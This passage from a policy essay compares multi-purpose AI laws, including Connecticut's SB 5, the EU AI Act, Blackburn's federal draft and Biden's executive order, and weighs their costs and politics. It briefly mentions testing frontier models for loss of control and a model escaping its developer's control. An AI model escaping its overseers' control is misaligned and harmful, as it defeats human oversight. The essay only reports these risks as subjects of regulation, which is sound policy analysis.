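Under the transparency rules, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and companies that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark them in a way software can detect. These rules apply even if the system isn't high-risk.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These stricter rules cover similar subjects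 to California's SB 53.

A developer in the top tier doesn't have to follow the hiring rules unless it also sells or uses hiring software. If the ranking program runs on another company's large model, that company must meet the general-purpose duties and the software company must meet the high-risk ones. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. A legislature can therefore put frontier rules inside a much broader statute without applying every duty to every firm.

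### Connecticut's package

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, has 39 sections and 74 pages. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in May 2026, a year after his veto threat helped defeat an earlier AI bill. According to *SB 5 in Five*, a guide from the privacy research group Future of Privacy Forum, the act "stitches together" targeted obligations instead of creating a single framework. The obligations take effect on various dates between October 2026 and January 2028.

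The chapter on **companion chatbots** covers AI that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a published procedure for detecting signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and referring the user to help. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If a user could mistake it for a person, the operator must either permanently display a notice that it is AI or repeat the notice every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. With minors, operators must take measures to prevent sexual or romantic conversations and manipulative techniques, such as faking distress when a child tries to leave. They must also offer parents tools to manage screen time.

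The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't define the "evidence-based methods" operators must use or the "inappropriate emotional dependence" they must prevent. But the chapter is better targeted than Utah's bill, because coverage depends on how a chatbot behaves rather than on computing power. A company that supplies a model to other businesses is exempt to the extent that it doesn't alone decide how the model will interact with users.

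**Employment tools.** If a Connecticut hospital deploys the ranking program on or after October 1, 2027, it must give each applicant a written notice before deciding. The notice must name the program, explain its purpose, list the kinds and sources of personal data it will use, describe how the program will assess that data, and provide a contact. The software company must give the hospital the information it needs, and the two can agree that the company will send the notices instead.

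The hospital doesn't have to assess the program's impact, explain a rejection or hear an appeal, all of which Colorado's 2024 act required. Connecticut also defines a substantial factor more narrowly. The output must meaningfully alter the outcome, whereas in Colorado it only had to be capable of altering it. In place of those duties, SB 5 changes the state's existing discrimination law. An employer can't use the software as a defense, and a court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring it. The law also relies more on the applicant, who has to suspect discrimination and complain. She learns from the notice that software will assess her, but not how it ranked her against anyone else.

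**Content provenance.** Companies whose image, audio or video generators are open to the public and have more than a million monthly users must embed provenance data, which shows where a file came from, in what the generators produce. They must also make the data hard to remove. Both requirements apply only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable. Morrison Foerster notes that California's similar law also requires these companies to offer a free tool for detecting AI content.

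**Frontier whistleblowers.** SB 5's whistleblower provisions take most of their definitions from California's SB 53, but the bill requires no safety framework, transparency report or incident report. Its protections for employees who manage catastrophic risks resemble California's, and large developers have until January 2027 to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Unlike California's, Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model's escape from its developer's control. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million in California. Such a fine is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order matters much more.

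**Layoff notices.** Federal law already requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. In Connecticut they must now also report whether the layoffs are related to AI "or another technological change". This adds very little work for employers, but the answers may not reveal much about AI. Unless the Labor Department's form separates the two causes, a company that replaced workers with a conveyor belt could give the same answer as one that replaced its call center with chatbots.

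A **regulatory sandbox** lets companies test products temporarily under lighter rules. SB 5 tells the state's economic development commissioner to draw up a plan for one and recommend any necessary legislation by January 2028, but it doesn't create the sandbox itself.

A further chapter, on social media, applies from January 2028. Platforms must establish that a user is an adult or get a parent's consent before showing a personalized feed. The default limit for minors is one hour of that feed a day. A health warning must fill at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds on the first visit each day. Another chapter requires anyone selling an AI subscription to disclose the limits it may place on the service. This duty covers any product that incorporates a system capable of generating recommendations, so it would arguably apply even to a music service that suggests songs.

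The act also creates a pilot program for independent verifiers of AI models. The state may approve up to five verifiers, and companies can choose whether to seek verification. A company sued over an injury within the program's scope could use its verification as evidence, but not against the state.

Klein's complaint applies especially well to one part of SB 5, the Connecticut AI Academy. A public college must open this online program by the end of 2026, and the statute gives the academy ten tasks, including courses for teenagers, marketing help for small businesses and training for schoolteachers in consultation with their unions. Other sections require state agencies to publicize it to people claiming unemployment benefits, tenants of housing authorities, parents of infants who receive home visits and families in the state's baby bond program. All ten tasks belong to one public project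 with a short deadline and could slow it down, but the chatbot and hiring rules can still start on time if that happens.

### "Targeted" or "comprehensive"?

Morrison Foerster says that Connecticut has taken a "targeted approach", because SB 5 regulates particular uses of AI and sets up no general system for governing it. At another law firm, Holland & Knight, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) call the act comprehensive in the title of their alert, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, and list the many subjects it covers. But the firms' views overlap. Morrison Foerster also calls SB 5 one of the most wide-ranging state AI laws so far, and Marmor and colleagues observe that its employment rules require no risk assessments. Their alert also describes a right for chatbot users to sue and a duty to explain adverse hiring decisions, but neither appears in the relevant chapters of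 the enacted law, so they may have worked partly from an earlier draft.

Both labels are accurate, but they describe different things. SB 5 covers many subjects, but each chapter tends to apply to a limited group of firms and require a few specific actions. For a business, the number of chapters that apply to it matters more than either label. The hospital in the example must give hiring notices and, if it carries out a mass layoff, answer one more question on a form. A chatbot it uses only to support patient care would not count as a companion unless the hospital marketed it as one.

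The subscription, whistleblower and provenance chapters all apply to a company like OpenAI, which trains frontier models and sells subscriptions to a popular chatbot that can produce images. The companion chapter may apply too. A package law can therefore require little of most businesses while placing many duties on a few large developers. Those developers have more staff to handle the work than a small contractor in San Francisco, and the duties concern separate activities, so training an employee hotline's staff doesn't delay the engineers who embed data in images.

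Separate chapters also make a law easier to repair. Connecticut's one-hour limit on personalized feeds resembles a Virginia rule that a court recently blocked. If a court blocked Connecticut's limit too, the hiring notice requirements would probably survive, because they have their own definitions, covered firms and starting date. Colorado's duties were harder to separate, because the hospital's impact assessment drew on the developer's documents, and both companies' paperwork supported the presumption that they had used reasonable care.

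### Blackburn's federal package

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a proposed federal package, is much harder to defend. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft in March 2026. The draft was nearly 300 pages long and incorporated proposals from both parties, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird counts 17 titles in it.

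According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. It would end Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Social media platforms would have to protect users under 17 from harms such as mental illness and severe harassment. The draft also covers the following:

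- training AI on copyrighted work without permission would not count as fair use;
- people could hold companies liable for distributing unauthorized digital copies of their voice or appearance;
- outside auditors would check AI systems for discrimination based on political affiliation;
- certain companies would report to the Labor Department every quarter on jobs affected by AI;
- data center owners would have to make agreements protecting consumers from higher electricity rates or lose some federal support.

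The part of the bill closest to a frontier law is a Department of Energy evaluation program that would test advanced systems and collect data on dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons by adversaries. According to a National Law Review article, a December 2025 outline of the bill also included catastrophic-risk protocols for frontier developers and regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security.

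Most of these aims don't depend on one another. Repealing Section 230 would change the legal position of a knitting forum that has never used AI. Congress could exclude AI output from Section 230 and leave the forum's protection in place. That would address the reasonable concern that AI companies might invoke Section 230 when a chatbot harms someone, and that their immunity would leave a duty of care with little effect. Under the current draft, a legislator who wants the government to test models for loss of control would also have to accept a new liability regime for most of the internet and a law that settles the copyright dispute in favor of artists and publishers.

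The duties also overlap more than Connecticut's do. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would face the duty of care, product-liability suits, child-safety rules, copyright subpoenas and political audits, all for the same product. Some of these could conflict. A developer worried about foreseeable harm would make its chatbot refuse more requests, and an auditor looking for bias would probably criticize uneven refusals on political subjects.

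The draft's breadth may even undermine its main purpose. Blackburn's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* presents a comprehensive law as the way to replace conflicting state rules with a single national standard. Yet Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* finds that a general savings clause, which preserves other laws, may leave states substantial room for their own rules on consumer protection, bias audits and transparency. The Mondaq copy of the firm's analysis adds that the child-safety title expressly allows states to go further. Many parents would welcome that, but it is a strict case of Klein's complaint, because adding child safety to the bill also added an exception to the single rulebook.

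None of this counts against Connecticut's design, because its chapters mostly affect different activities. Someone can support that kind of package and still oppose one that imposes several unrelated duties on the same product.

### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal text issued in October 2023, covered nearly as many subjects. Its eight aims were safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, better government use of AI, and American leadership abroad. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

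The order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, so despite its breadth, it placed few direct duties on companies. Its main requirement for AI developers applied only to those training models with more than 10^26 operations, who had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Different agencies could work on the order's eight aims at the same time, unlike an apartment developer who has to wait for one city approval after another. California later used the same 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53, so part of this broad order became a standard feature of narrow frontier laws.

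The number of purposes depends on how finely one divides a text, so the counts in this table are approximate.

| | Purposes | Covered firms | Separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024 text) | About three | Developers and deployers of AI used in eight kinds of decision; fewer duties for many deployers with under 50 staff | One linked set for developers and deployers, repeated across sectors; a separate notice for AI that interacts with consumers |
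| EU AI Act | At least four | Developers and deployers, depending on the use; developers of general-purpose models | Bans, high-risk duties, transparency rules and general-purpose model duties, with a stricter tier for systemic risk |
| Connecticut SB 5 | About eight | A different group for each chapter, with the most overlap among large AI developers | Seven sets: subscriptions, whistleblowers, companions, employment, provenance, social media and layoffs |
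| Blackburn's draft | At least ten | AI developers and deployers, online platforms, data center owners and certain employers | About ten sets, several of them on the same AI products |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Eight | Mainly federal agencies; developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters | Many tasks for agencies; a few reporting duties for companies |

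## What does each added purpose cost, and who pays?

Apart from winning or losing votes, an added purpose can weaken a law in two ways. The law may rely on one rule to meet goals that no single rule can meet at once, and the officials and compliance staff carrying it out may neglect whichever goals are hardest to measure. Economists have formal results on both problems. Added purposes also cost money, although published estimates suggest that the total depends at least as much on how many firms and systems the law covers as on how many purposes it has.

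### Tinbergen's rule

Economists call the things a government controls, such as tax rates, its instruments. The results it wants, such as a certain level of employment, are its targets. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, worked out that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as independent targets to hit all its targets together.

A small example shows why. Suppose a government has one instrument, *z*, and each unit of it raises one target by 2 and another by 3:

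$$y_1 = 2z, \qquad y_2 = 3z$$

If the government wants the targets to reach 10 and 12, it needs *z* to be 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so it must miss at least one of them. Suppose it also has an instrument, *w*, that raises only the first target, by 1 per unit. It can then hit both targets by setting *z* to 4 and *w* to 2. If *w* had moved the two targets in the same proportion as *z* does, it would not have helped, which is why the instruments have to be independent.

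Hiring software raises the same problem. Suppose a legislature wants less discrimination and more privacy, but regulates only how long employers keep applicants' data. Employers need the data to test for bias, but deleting it early better protects privacy, so no retention period is good for both. The legislature can set a short period and still get the testing if it also requires employers to send the data to an independent tester, who deletes it after the test.

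The rule is therefore a reason not to use one duty to serve many aims. The chip program came close to doing this, because every condition relied on the same instrument, a grant that a company could accept or refuse only as a whole. But the rule is not an objection to a package law with a separate instrument for each aim. If chatbot rules affect only children's safety and notice rules affect only hiring, a legislature can adjust each without affecting the other.

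Tinbergen's rule seldom fits real laws exactly. Connecticut's social media chapter protects children by requiring platforms to determine who is an adult, which may mean collecting more personal data, so a measure meant to protect children may also affect privacy. The rule is also strictest for exact numerical targets, which AI laws rarely set. If a legislature only wants to keep discrimination and privacy breaches below certain levels, a single duty might achieve both.

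### Effort goes where someone is measuring

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer gives one worker several tasks but can measure only some of them well. Its example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure.

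In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer can't see the effort and pays according to imperfect measurements of it. The worker's payoff, converted into money, is

$$\alpha^{T}\mu(t) + \beta - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{T}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

Here *t* is the list of efforts, μ(*t*) is the average measurements they produce, α is the reward for each measurement, β is the fixed part of the wage, and *C*(*t*) is the personal cost of the effort. The last term is the cost of risk. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk, *r*, and with the errors in measurement, Σ, because strong rewards based on unreliable measurements make pay unpredictable.

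Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that an hour on one task tires a worker as much as an hour on another. The worker then moves hours toward whichever task pays best, so raising the reward for a measurable task takes effort away from the others. An employer who also cares about those other tasks may do better to pay a flat wage. More generally, rewarding one task becomes less worthwhile as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

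At the hospital that ranks job applicants with software, one employee sends the notices, maintains the documents and checks whether the rankings are fair. An attorney general can easily count missing notices but would struggle to tell a careful bias test from a careless one, so if the hospital fears a fine, it will want her to spend her time on notices. If the legislature then adds a form about AI-related layoffs, with a deadline, the hospital's legal duty to check for bias stays the same, but she may spend fewer hours on it. The hospital could hire another employee, though a large AI developer could do so more easily than a small clinic.

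Narrow laws have this problem too. California's SB 53 has one main purpose, but it is much easier to check whether a developer published its safety framework on time than how well it judged whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Illinois's compliance audit improves measurement of what was already fairly easy to measure, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would attempt the harder judgment, which legislators care about more.

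Regulators also divide their effort among their goals. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. His main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of favoring timber production over its other goals. An AI regulator might similarly process many complaints about chatbot labels but spend too little time on unlikely disasters, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented.

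*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of a broad set of US federal agencies, found that those with more programs performed worse. Much of the difference seemed to come from programs that required an agency to both support and restrain the same people or firms, which left staff unsure of its priorities. Agencies with many programs may also have harder jobs, so the study doesn't prove that adding a program causes a decline. But it suggests that asking one office to both promote and police AI companies is riskier than giving it two unrelated subjects.

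One remedy for neglected goals is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make one person responsible for each task and put the easily measured tasks in a separate job from the others. The European Union partly follows this advice by dividing supervision of its AI Act between the AI Office and national authorities. Biber warns that dividing an agency is often impractical when its goals are intertwined. Congress can instead let a second agency comment on the first agency's decisions, or even block them. A veto protects the neglected goal better but brings delay and lawsuits. San Francisco's extra disability review is a remedy of this kind, so protecting a neglected goal can cause the delays Klein complained about.

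### A worked example of cost

In this invented example, two laws impose five duties each. One applies to 10 AI developers and costs each of them $1 million per duty. The other applies to 10,000 deployers and costs each of them $10,000 per duty.

| Invented law | Duties | Firms | Cost per duty for each firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer law | 5 | 10 | $1 million | $50 million |
| Deployer law | 5 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $500 million |
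| Deployer law with one duty | 1 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |

The deployer law costs ten times as much in total as the developer law, although each duty costs a firm one-hundredth as much. Cutting four of its five duties would still leave it twice as expensive. A legislator could also exempt half the deployers, which would save $250 million without removing any purpose.

The burden on each firm also depends on its revenue. The $5 million a developer pays is less than 1 percent of annual revenue if it earns over $500 million, while the $50,000 a deployer pays is 2.5 percent of revenue if it earns $2 million. Either firm may pass the cost on to its customers or workers.

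### California's estimate

California has an official cost estimate that treats several duties separately. Its privacy regulator issued rules that combine cybersecurity audits, risk assessments, rights concerning automated decisions, and updates to older privacy rules. The new rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

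Economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, prepared the original figures for the agency in Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. The California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) divides the first-year cost into about $2.0 billion for the audits, $835 million for automated decisions, $369 million for the updates and $207 million for risk assessments. Dropping the audits would have saved nearly ten times as much as dropping the risk assessments. The duties about automated decisions, which are closest to the AI laws discussed here, made up roughly a quarter of the total.

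The agency later halved its estimate while keeping all four parts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), narrowing the rules cut the projected ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) lists the changes. For example, profiling people for behavioral advertising no longer triggers a risk assessment, and the audits phase in through April 2030.

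Some of this saving left other people with less protection. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that the narrower definition leaves out software that assists human decision-makers without fully replacing them, even though people tend to rely on it too much. If EPIC is right about the definition, an applicant could lose her rights because a manager glanced at the program's ranking before rejecting her.

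The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the final estimate at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses, or about $92,000 each. It also estimates that a "typical" business would have ongoing costs of $20,431 a year, or about $204,000 over ten years, more than twice that average. Presumably many of the businesses owe only some of the duties, so neither figure describes them all. In response to an earlier draft, CalChamber (2025), a business group, argued that the agency had drastically understated the costs. The agency had an interest in showing that its rules were affordable, and CalChamber's members would have to pay for them.

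The agency puts the benefits at $282 billion, almost sixty times the cost. The only benefit it quantifies is a reduction in cybercrime, which IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* attributes to the audits and risk assessments. The $282 billion excludes any benefit from fairer or more transparent automated decisions, because the agency didn't estimate their dollar value. A legislator therefore can't use the total to judge whether that part of the package was worth including.

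The agency also lists a less stringent alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, more than the rules it adopted, and produce only $60.1 billion in benefits. This is odd, because a rule that requires less of fewer firms shouldn't cost more. The most likely explanation is that the agency calculated the alternatives against the earlier, broader draft and didn't update them.

Legislatures' fiscal notes, including those for Colorado's act and the frontier laws, mainly estimate a bill's effect on the government's own budget, so a small number in one doesn't mean that the law is cheap. Companies' costs can be far larger. Under California's privacy rules, for example, the agency expects to spend only $129,035 a year on complaints and filings, while businesses would pay an average of $480 million a year.

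The same figures allow a rough comparison with the frontier laws. If ten large developers together spent as much as California's businesses will under the privacy rules, each would spend $48 million a year. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents seem unlikely to cost that much, though changing a model or delaying its release could.

### The European dispute

The European Commission also hired outside researchers to estimate the cost of its AI Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022) calculated that compliance would cost up to 17 percent of the investment in an AI system for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements. The researchers did the work in late 2020, before the Commission published its proposal.

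Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used their work to reach a much larger figure in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also warned that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he seemed to have applied the 17 percent to all AI spending. They had assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent. Using their 10 percent would by itself reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion, and accounting for practices that companies already followed would reduce it further.

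In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of systems the law would treat as high-risk. His critics agree. Both sides estimated the cost of the same requirements, and their estimates differed tenfold mainly because they disagreed about that fraction.

Mueller's figure for small firms is harder to dismiss. He estimated that a high-risk product could cost a small company up to €400,000, about 40 percent of annual profit for a company with €10 million in turnover. Voss (2022), a critique published by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, repeats the 40 percent figure. Most of the cost comes from a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check and document its products. CEPS puts this at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Commission staff left it out of their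 estimate because they thought most AI companies already had one. That may be true of medical device manufacturers, but a new software company could well have to set one up. Its costs would then be 40 percent of profit in the first year and about 7 percent a year afterwards, if profits stayed the same.

Neither side put a value on the harm the law might prevent. The UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the EU study calculated only compliance costs. Mueller's total also leaves out benefits.

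### Estimates from opponents of state laws

The best-known economic estimates for Colorado's 2024 act come from groups that wanted Congress to override such laws. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cite a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the act. The Chamber then modeled the same requirements nationwide. It estimated that the country could lose 92,000 jobs if the requirements slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17 percent, and up to 713,000 if they lowered productivity by 1 percent.

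The larger number is nearly eight times the smaller one, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed productivity loss. A model can estimate the effects of such a loss, but it can't show that sending notices and assessing hiring software would cause one. Crenshaw and Richards mention no benefits from preventing discrimination.

They are also misleading about who would pay for California's privacy rules. They cite compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses and suggest that a coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. But most coffee shops would owe nothing. California's estimate counts at most 27,659 small businesses, and many of the companies it covers qualify because they meet a $28 million threshold.

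CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) contains the largest number in the debate. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, with $39 billion from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from extra tax revenue. CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes.

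For the contractors, CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would increase its use by 20 percent. That gives a 3 percent gain on $1.3 trillion of federal spending. For the taxes, CCIA takes an estimate from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton group that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and credits the entire increase to preemption. This would make sense only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained, but CCIA's contractor calculation assumes that preemption would increase AI use by only 20 percent. Applying that 20 percent, which is itself a guess, to the tax estimate would reduce the $561 billion to roughly $100 billion.

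Wagener, the CCIA economist who produced the $600 billion figure, has also published an estimate of up to $269 billion. Neither estimate helps in choosing between narrow and multi-purpose laws. The $600 billion estimate treats state AI laws as a single obstacle, whether they govern frontier models or election deepfakes, and leaves out any harm they might prevent.

Opponents of state laws have a good reason to think compliance estimates can be too low. Levine (2025), in the Cato Institute paper *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, points out that the long-run cost of regulation includes products that companies never develop. A survey of compliance spending omits a diagnostic tool that nobody builds, but it also omits a rejected applicant who never learns that the software made a mistake. The table shows how little the main estimates cover.

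| Estimate | Who produced it | Benefits counted |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules: $4.8 billion over ten years | California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules | Reduced cybercrime only |
| EU AI Act: up to 17 percent of investment in a high-risk system | Renda and colleagues, for the European Commission | None |
| EU AI Act: €31 billion over five years | Mueller, at a think tank critical of the proposal | None |
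| Colorado's 2024 act: 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 | Common Sense Institute, cited by Crenshaw and Richards | None mentioned |
| Preemption of state laws: $600 billion saved through 2035 | CCIA, a technology trade association | None from state laws |

### When combining duties saves money

A combined law can also cost companies less to comply with than several separate ones. Part of the cost of complying with any law is working out what it means and which systems it covers, and setting up a way to report to the regulator. If five duties share their definitions, regulator and annual filing, a company does this work once.

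The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most and multiply across states. The center cites this as a reason to pause state AI laws. But the same reasoning favors combining duties within a state, since a firm subject to five separate laws could pay the fixed cost five times.

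In the invented deployer law, if $6,000 of each $10,000 goes to this shared work, five separate laws would still cost a firm $50,000. One law with five duties would cost it $6,000 plus five times $4,000, or $26,000. Across 10,000 firms, combining the duties in one law would cut the total from $500 million to $260 million.

California's privacy rules allow this kind of saving. According to the agency's statement of reasons, a company can use a risk assessment it prepared for another purpose, including compliance with another state's law, if the assessment meets California's requirements. A company can also reuse earlier cybersecurity work for its audit. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar provision, and CEPS notes that a European company's quality management system makes it cheaper to bring later products into compliance. None of this shows how much companies save. Claims about such savings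 also call for caution because, according to Voss, the Commission once estimated the savings from harmonizing European privacy law without estimating the new law's costs.

A firm gets these savings only if it has several of the duties. Connecticut's package saves little for an employer that only has to send hiring notices, and more for a large AI developer covered by several chapters. A single regulator also saves companies some trouble, but one with more tasks than it can handle is more likely to neglect those that are hard to measure.

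The added cost of a combined bill depends heavily on what the legislature would have passed otherwise. In the invented example, combining all five duties saves $240 million compared with passing them as separate laws, but adds $160 million compared with passing only one.

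## Does adding purposes help or hurt a bill's chances of passing?

Dayen argued that attaching conditions to public spending wins allies for it, and the same reasoning extends to votes. A legislator with no interest in frontier models may still vote for a frontier bill that also protects job applicants. But the hiring rules give employers a reason to lobby against a bill that would otherwise affect only a few AI developers. An added purpose can therefore gain some votes and lose others, and most bills also need a governor or president to sign them.

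### An invented chamber

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a 100-seat chamber. It has 45 with only a chapter on frontier AI. The sponsor adds a chapter on hiring software, and 20 opponents now support the bill because they want the hiring rules more than they dislike the frontier ones. Ten of the original 45 supporters leave because they think the hiring rules will burden employers, so the bill has 55 votes. The sponsor then adds a copyright chapter, which gains 5 votes and loses 12, leaving the bill with 48, too few to pass.

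| Chapters in the bill | Votes gained | Votes lost | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | | | 45 | Fails |
| Frontier and hiring | 20 | 10 | 55 | Passes |
| Frontier, hiring and copyright | 5 | 12 | 48 | Fails |

The bill fails with only the frontier chapter, passes when the hiring chapter is added, and fails again when the copyright chapter is added too, though it comes closer to passing than the frontier chapter did by itself. The number of chapters alone therefore doesn't explain the results.

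Members could also trade votes across two separate bills, with the frontier group and the hiring group each promising to support the other's bill. But the bills would come up at different times, and once the hiring bill had passed, its supporters could break their promise to vote for the frontier bill. Putting both chapters in one bill removes that risk, which is one reason legislatures write packages.

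The sponsor can also weaken a chapter instead of dropping it. If weaker hiring duties still attracted all 20 new supporters but drove away only 4 of the old ones, the bill would have 61 votes. The sponsor could then add the copyright chapter and still pass the bill with 54.

The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a series of vote trades can leave every member of a legislature worse off. This can happen because each trade benefits the members who make it but imposes losses on the others. Klein has a similar worry about many small requirements adding up. A package can pass because each chapter has a few determined supporters, even if most members would be better off with no bill.

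### Logrolls and riders

The frontier and hiring chapters form a logroll, in which each part needs the other's supporters to pass. A rider, by contrast, is an unpopular measure that its sponsor attaches to a bill that would pass easily without it. In the invented chamber, a budget with 70 supporters can pass with a clause that only 20 members want, as long as no more than 19 of the 70 abandon the budget over it.

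Most state constitutions, 43 by the usual count, limit a bill to one subject, partly to prevent such combinations. Michael Gilbert, a law professor, argues in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) that courts should use these rules against riders but allow logrolls, because a logroll can leave a majority better off. California has a single-subject rule, while Connecticut and Congress do not. Courts usually interpret "subject" broadly, so a bill whose parts all concern AI would probably survive. One example of such a bill is California's SB 53, which combined a public computing cluster with safety duties and whistleblower protections. Connecticut's package would be somewhat easier to challenge in a state with a single-subject rule, because its limits on social media feeds apply whether or not a platform uses AI in the ordinary sense.

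Research on Congress suggests that joining a larger bill can help a measure pass. In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), the political scientist Glen Krutz describes how leaders attach measures that might stall alone to omnibus bills, large packages that cover many subjects. But those packages often contain something members feel they have to pass, such as a budget. A bill containing only AI proposals has no such item, so the success of budget packages is a poor guide to its chances.

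Attaching a provision to a budget bill doesn't guarantee that it will pass. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. The House passed the package, including the moratorium, by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted yes, said afterward that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn forced a separate vote on the moratorium, and senators voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

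The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after talks over a weaker version collapsed. But the two votes show how much a rider's survival depends on procedure. House members had to accept or reject the moratorium along with their party's tax cuts, while senators could remove it and keep the rest. The Trump administration tried again that year to add preemption to another bill, and failed.

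This addition would have removed regulation, and most of its supporters complain about overloaded AI laws. Both sides regularly load bills with unrelated aims.

### Connecticut's two attempts

Connecticut's SB 2 and SB 5 make a fairly good comparison because the same state senator, James Maroney, wrote both, and both needed Governor Lamont's signature. SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2025, but the House declined to take it up after Lamont threatened a veto. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reported that SB 5 passed the Senate 32–4 on April 21, 2026. Lamont signed it the following month.

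The successful bill was similar in scope to the 2025 bill, as Maroney acknowledged. Both bills also passed the Senate, so neither breadth nor a shortage of Senate votes can explain why only one became law. Something must have changed for Lamont, who had long worried that heavy regulation would hurt businesses and slow innovation.

Part of the answer is that SB 5 contained two of the governor's own proposals, SB 86 on the regulatory sandbox and House Bill 5037 on young people's use of social media and chatbots. Maroney folded in both, along with hiring provisions from the legislature's labor committee. New chapters attract members in the invented chamber, but here two of them also gave the governor, whose opposition had stopped the previous bill, a reason to sign.

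The duties also became lighter. The 2025 bill had started out with Colorado-style duties on high-risk systems, and SB 5 has no general framework on algorithmic discrimination. The text that PPC Land described in April 2026 was also stricter in several places than the law Lamont signed:

- Employers would have had to explain an adverse decision to the applicant and let her correct personal data she hadn't supplied herself.
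- Parents could have sued over harmful companion chatbots.
- All developers of systems that generate synthetic content would have had to label it, not only those with more than a million monthly users.
- Companion chatbots would have had to remind adults as well as minors every hour that they were AI.

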